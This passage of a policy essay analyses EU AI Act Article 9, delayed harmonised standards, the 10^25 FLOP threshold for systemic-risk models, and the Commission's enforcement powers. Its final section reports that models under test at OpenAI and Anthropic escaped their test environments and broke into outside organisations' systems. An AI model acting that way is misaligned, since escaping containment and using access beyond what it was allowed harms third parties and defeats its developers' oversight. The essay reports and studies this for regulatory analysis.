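Much of Schuett's reading still applies to the final law. The Act adopted the conventional definition of risk, which he had taken from Guide 51. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, keeps the same basic steps and the same three kinds of measure.

The most important change is in paragraph 3, which limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. The Council had proposed this limit to replace the duty to assess foreseeable misuse, and Schuett noted that it would narrow providers' responsibility. The final law contains both the limit and the misuse duty.

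This limit makes sense for dangers outside a provider's control, such as an employer that ignores the instructions. But it fits badly with the last step of Schuett's loop. On a literal reading, if no design change or information can reasonably reduce a serious risk, that risk falls outside Article 9, and the provider does not have to stop because of it. A court might reject that reading, since it would exempt some of the worst risks from a provision meant to protect health, safety and rights. The paragraph on acceptability also refers to the system's "overall residual risk", which suggests a broader reading.

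The draft also required providers to tell users about the residual risks they had judged acceptable. The final article has no such sentence and refers instead to the Act's general rules on information for deployers. The special rule for children now extends to other vulnerable groups.

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 9, but it may narrow where the article applies. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where Article 9 and other high-risk duties may be limited for products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Such limits are allowed only where those laws protect people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, which could clarify what "acceptable" means.

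Schuett reported a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaching Article 9. Legislators later lowered this to €15 million or 3%. The omnibus also applies the lower of the two figures to "small mid-caps", companies just above the official size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. Schuett expected actual fines to be well below the limit. He left open whether an injured person could rely on Article 9 to claim compensation. In some member states, that depends on whether the article is meant to protect individuals.

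### The missing standards

Technical standards were supposed to supply much of the detail that Article 9 lacks. The European Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to write them. It told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews each finished standard and, if the assessment is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a harmonised standard, and a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in another way, but must then show that its own method is good enough.

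In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and, according to the European Parliament's timeline, a second one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national members supported a draft at the consultation stage, the organisations could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a first version with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

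By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a provider uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Its main use is to show compliance with Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". The standard does not settle whether a provider has met Article 9.

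The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Its drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The formal consultation began in May 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's standards body took comments until 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, later than the emergency target.

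The draft standard will not fill the gap that Schuett identified. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the recruitment chatbot would need a management policy for choosing its limit and criteria for both individual and overall residual risks, but it would still choose the limit itself. Leaving this choice to providers may be unavoidable in one document that covers exam marking, credit scoring and surgical robots, but it means that a provider could follow the standard exactly and still face a dispute over whether its limit was too lax.

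The draft does more for the three changes that Schuett proposed, which he thought could go either into Article 9 or into the standards:

- **Organisational roles.** He wanted rules on who is responsible for managing risk within a company. Article 9 has none, but the draft standard has sections on management's responsibilities and the competence of staff.
- **A check that the system works.** He suggested evaluating the risk management system's effectiveness, most obviously through internal audit. Article 9 requires only regular review. The draft has sections on reviewing the process, though none of its headings mentions an internal audit.
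- **Collective and societal risks.** He wanted the law to make clear that it covers these risks and not just risks to the provider. Article 9 now specifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft excludes risks faced by organisations and counts harm to groups as well as individuals. It counts damage to the environment or critical infrastructure only if that damage can injure people or interfere with their rights.

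Even if CEN and CENELEC publish on schedule, the Commission must review the standard before it has legal effect. The review took about three months for EN 18286. A similar review would end in early July 2027, leaving providers five months to apply the standard before the first high-risk duties begin.

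## Whether tiers fit general-purpose and frontier models, 2022 to 2026

An AI system's tier, and with it the duty to manage risk under Article 9, depends on what the system is for. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and firms can build it into many systems, so it has no single purpose to classify. The same language model might answer customers for a furniture shop, assess loan applications for a bank and rank CVs for an employer. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are even harder to classify because people fear some uses, such as help with a cyberattack, that no provider would list in its instructions.

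The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. The Council later suggested extending Article 9 to general-purpose AI systems, while amendments discussed in Parliament ranged from a similar extension to excluding such systems from the Act entirely.

Neither full extension nor full exclusion would have worked well. If the rules had applied in full, a model's developer would have had to run the risk management loop for every foreseeable use, from exam marking to policing, without knowing who would use the model or how. If models had been excluded, the firms building on them would have had to do all the compliance work. The firm selling the recruitment chatbot can filter out abusive replies, but it probably cannot retrain somebody else's model or find out what was in the training data.

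Under the final Act, the recruitment firm must meet the high-risk duties for its system, and the provider of the underlying model has separate duties under Chapter V. The European Parliament summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### Two levels of duties

Chapter V has two tiers of its own. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model.

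The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. Examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of human control. Providers of upper-tier models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

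A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Since nobody has an agreed way to measure these, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this figure from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in its training data:

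training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token: about two when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it needs 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer used about 24 trillion tokens.

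A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

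The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when it is below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its ability to use tools can be decisive. A provider must wait six months after designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

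### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025. The European Parliament notes that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, cannot give a provider the legal presumption of compliance.

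Providers that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a safety and security framework before they release a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must specify in the framework what triggers an evaluation, which risks they consider and how they will reduce them. They look for risks by working through scenarios and consulting experts, and then test the model, for example by having people try to make it misbehave. They must decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding with development or deployment.

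To make that decision, the provider defines its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. For cyber offence, an invented set might look like this:

1. The model helps a beginner to repeat a known attack.
2. The model finds and exploits unknown flaws with an expert's help.
3. The model breaks into well-defended networks on its own.

One provider might release a tier 2 model with filters and monitoring while a competitor considers tier 2 unacceptable with any safeguards, and both could be following the Code. The first provider's model would have a low net risk at best.

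The Code thus leaves the same gap as the draft standard for Article 9, because both let providers choose their own limits. The gap matters more for the Code because the potential harms are larger. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has far fewer providers to watch than the national authorities responsible for high-risk systems, so it can examine each provider's framework more closely.

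The duties in Chapter V started in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now demand model evaluations, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, wherever the provider is based. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information.

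### Does the compute line pick out the right models?

Compute has a practical advantage over most other measures because developers know it early. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites the Act's preamble for the point that developers plan and allocate compute before training begins. A provider can therefore learn its tier before the model exists, when there is still time to prepare the evaluations. Epoch AI, a research group, also considers compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks.

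The relationship is loose, though, and it changes over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the price of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about training, but some of the saving comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. If the training compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, and a new model with that capability would fall below the threshold.

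Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute to let it work through a question at length before replying. Fine-tuning before release counts toward the threshold, but this later compute does not. Two copies of one model could therefore have the same training compute but very different abilities, depending on how much compute each uses to answer.

More models are passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least that much compute to train, though it had to infer some of these figures from benchmark scores because developers had not published the details. The number is probably well above 33 now, because Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

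These criticisms imply opposite changes to the compute threshold. The Commission should lower it if models can reach dangerous capabilities with less and less training compute, but raise it as the frontier moves if the upper tier is only for the most advanced models. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports raising it, but a model does not become less able to help with a cyberattack because a better one has come out. Raising the threshold would make most sense if the harm depends on being ahead of defences, which is probably true of some cyber risks and less true of biological ones.

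Governments have mostly argued for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But as of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text in force after the omnibus is still 10^25, and in April the Commission had not committed to an update.

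An outdated compute threshold does less damage than it would if compute alone decided a model's classification, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But both remedies take staff time, and the provider of a small but dangerous model has little reason to draw attention to it.

### Ebers's objection

Ebers, who criticised the fixed lists of high-risk uses, thinks Chapter V contradicts a risk-based approach altogether. The danger of a general-purpose model depends on what people use it for, but the chapter imposes duties on the model regardless of its use. In his view, the compute threshold does not fix this, because a count of operations measures neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm.

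He is right that compute is not the same as risk, and his objection is convincing for some of the lower tier's duties. A copyright policy may be a good idea, but the Act requires one from every provider, regardless of how much risk its model poses.

The objection is weaker for the upper tier. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in thousands of systems, so small risks can accumulate, as they do with farm pollution. Often only the model's provider can fix the flaw. Nobody has a reliable probability for the worst harms, so waiting for a proper estimate of risk would delay regulation for a long time. Using capability as a rough guide to severity is therefore reasonable, provided the regulator treats the result as a reason to look closer, not as a measurement of risk.

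### Other ways to draw the line

A capability threshold would classify models directly by what they can do. The Act already does this in principle, since high-impact capabilities are the legal test and compute only creates a presumption, but Article 51 specifies no benchmark that a model must reach. One reason may be that good tests do not exist for every kind of model. Epoch AI found no standardised benchmarks for frontier image and video models and had to rely partly on user preferences. The results of a capability test also come late, when the developer has already paid for training and wants to release the model.

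Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered a more direct method in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is the level above which risk is unacceptable. To use invented figures, a rule might forbid a model to raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing €1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. That limit equals €1 million of added expected harm a year.

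This alternative is the closest to the textbook definition of risk, and it makes the value judgement visible. A government can debate whether €1 million is too much, which it can hardly do with 10^25 FLOP. But nobody can yet estimate a change of 0.1 percentage points with any confidence. The three researchers therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In the cyberattack example, a company might conclude that a model able to break into a well-defended network unaided would exceed the limit, and then test for that ability.

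They also think that regulators, as the more legitimate body, should eventually set the risk thresholds. Another reason is that risks accumulate across companies. If ten models each raised the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points, and the effects added up, the total increase would be one percentage point even though every company had respected its limit.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead of the model. A company's duties would depend on features such as how much it spends on AI research and development. That spending changes less abruptly than the compute behind its latest model, and the duties could cover the company's security, its internal use of AI and its handling of several models together. This would bring AI law closer to the approach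 of British regulators in the 2000s, who scored firms. But it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, so it works best if frontier development stays expensive.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

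| What triggers the duties | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training ends | Becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve |
| Capability | After testing the model | Needs good tests, which some kinds of model lack |
| Estimated risk | After testing and forecasting | Nobody can estimate rare harms reliably |
| Size of the developer | Before any particular model exists | Misses small developers |

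Compute seems to be the best of these measures for deciding which companies to look at first, but the worst for deciding what they must do next. The EU uses a compute threshold together with duties to evaluate the model, which suits these strengths and limits fairly well, so the problem is more the threshold's age than the design.

### Harm during testing

All of this assumes that the danger begins when a company offers its model to others. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems, without any misuse by customers. The episodes raised the question of whether the Act applies to testing.

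Article 2(8) broadly exempts research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" (copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory). Another exemption covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts the tests outside the Act.

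Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, interprets the Act as applying once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. That would close part of the gap, because companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them. But Apollo accepts that the Act does not cover activities before deployment, so a model that was only being tested would still fall outside it.

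The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so a model that escaped a simulation and reached real companies over the internet does not easily fit the definition. A stronger argument for applying the Act is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale. If a company was testing a model it had already released, it would already have a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and weak containment could be evidence that it had failed in that duty.

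Some parts of the regime start earlier. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends, and the Code requires a decision on risk before further development. Neither rule creates a general legal duty to contain a model during testing. A law about products would naturally omit such a duty, since an untested medical device in a locked laboratory can harm few people outside it, but an AI agent with internet access can harm strangers before it becomes a product.

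The Commission has not accepted that the tests are outside its authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin, the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first such requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

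*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

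Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, had warned in August against spending all enforcement resources on cyber and loss-of-control risks. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), she argues that headlines should not drive enforcement and that the Commission should also check how providers treat fundamental rights. Black and Baldwin's work on how agencies choose their priorities supports her warning, since a regulator under political pressure can easily neglect slower and less visible harms. Still, the Commission has good reason to start with the break-ins, because they have already harmed outsiders and they test how far its powers extend.
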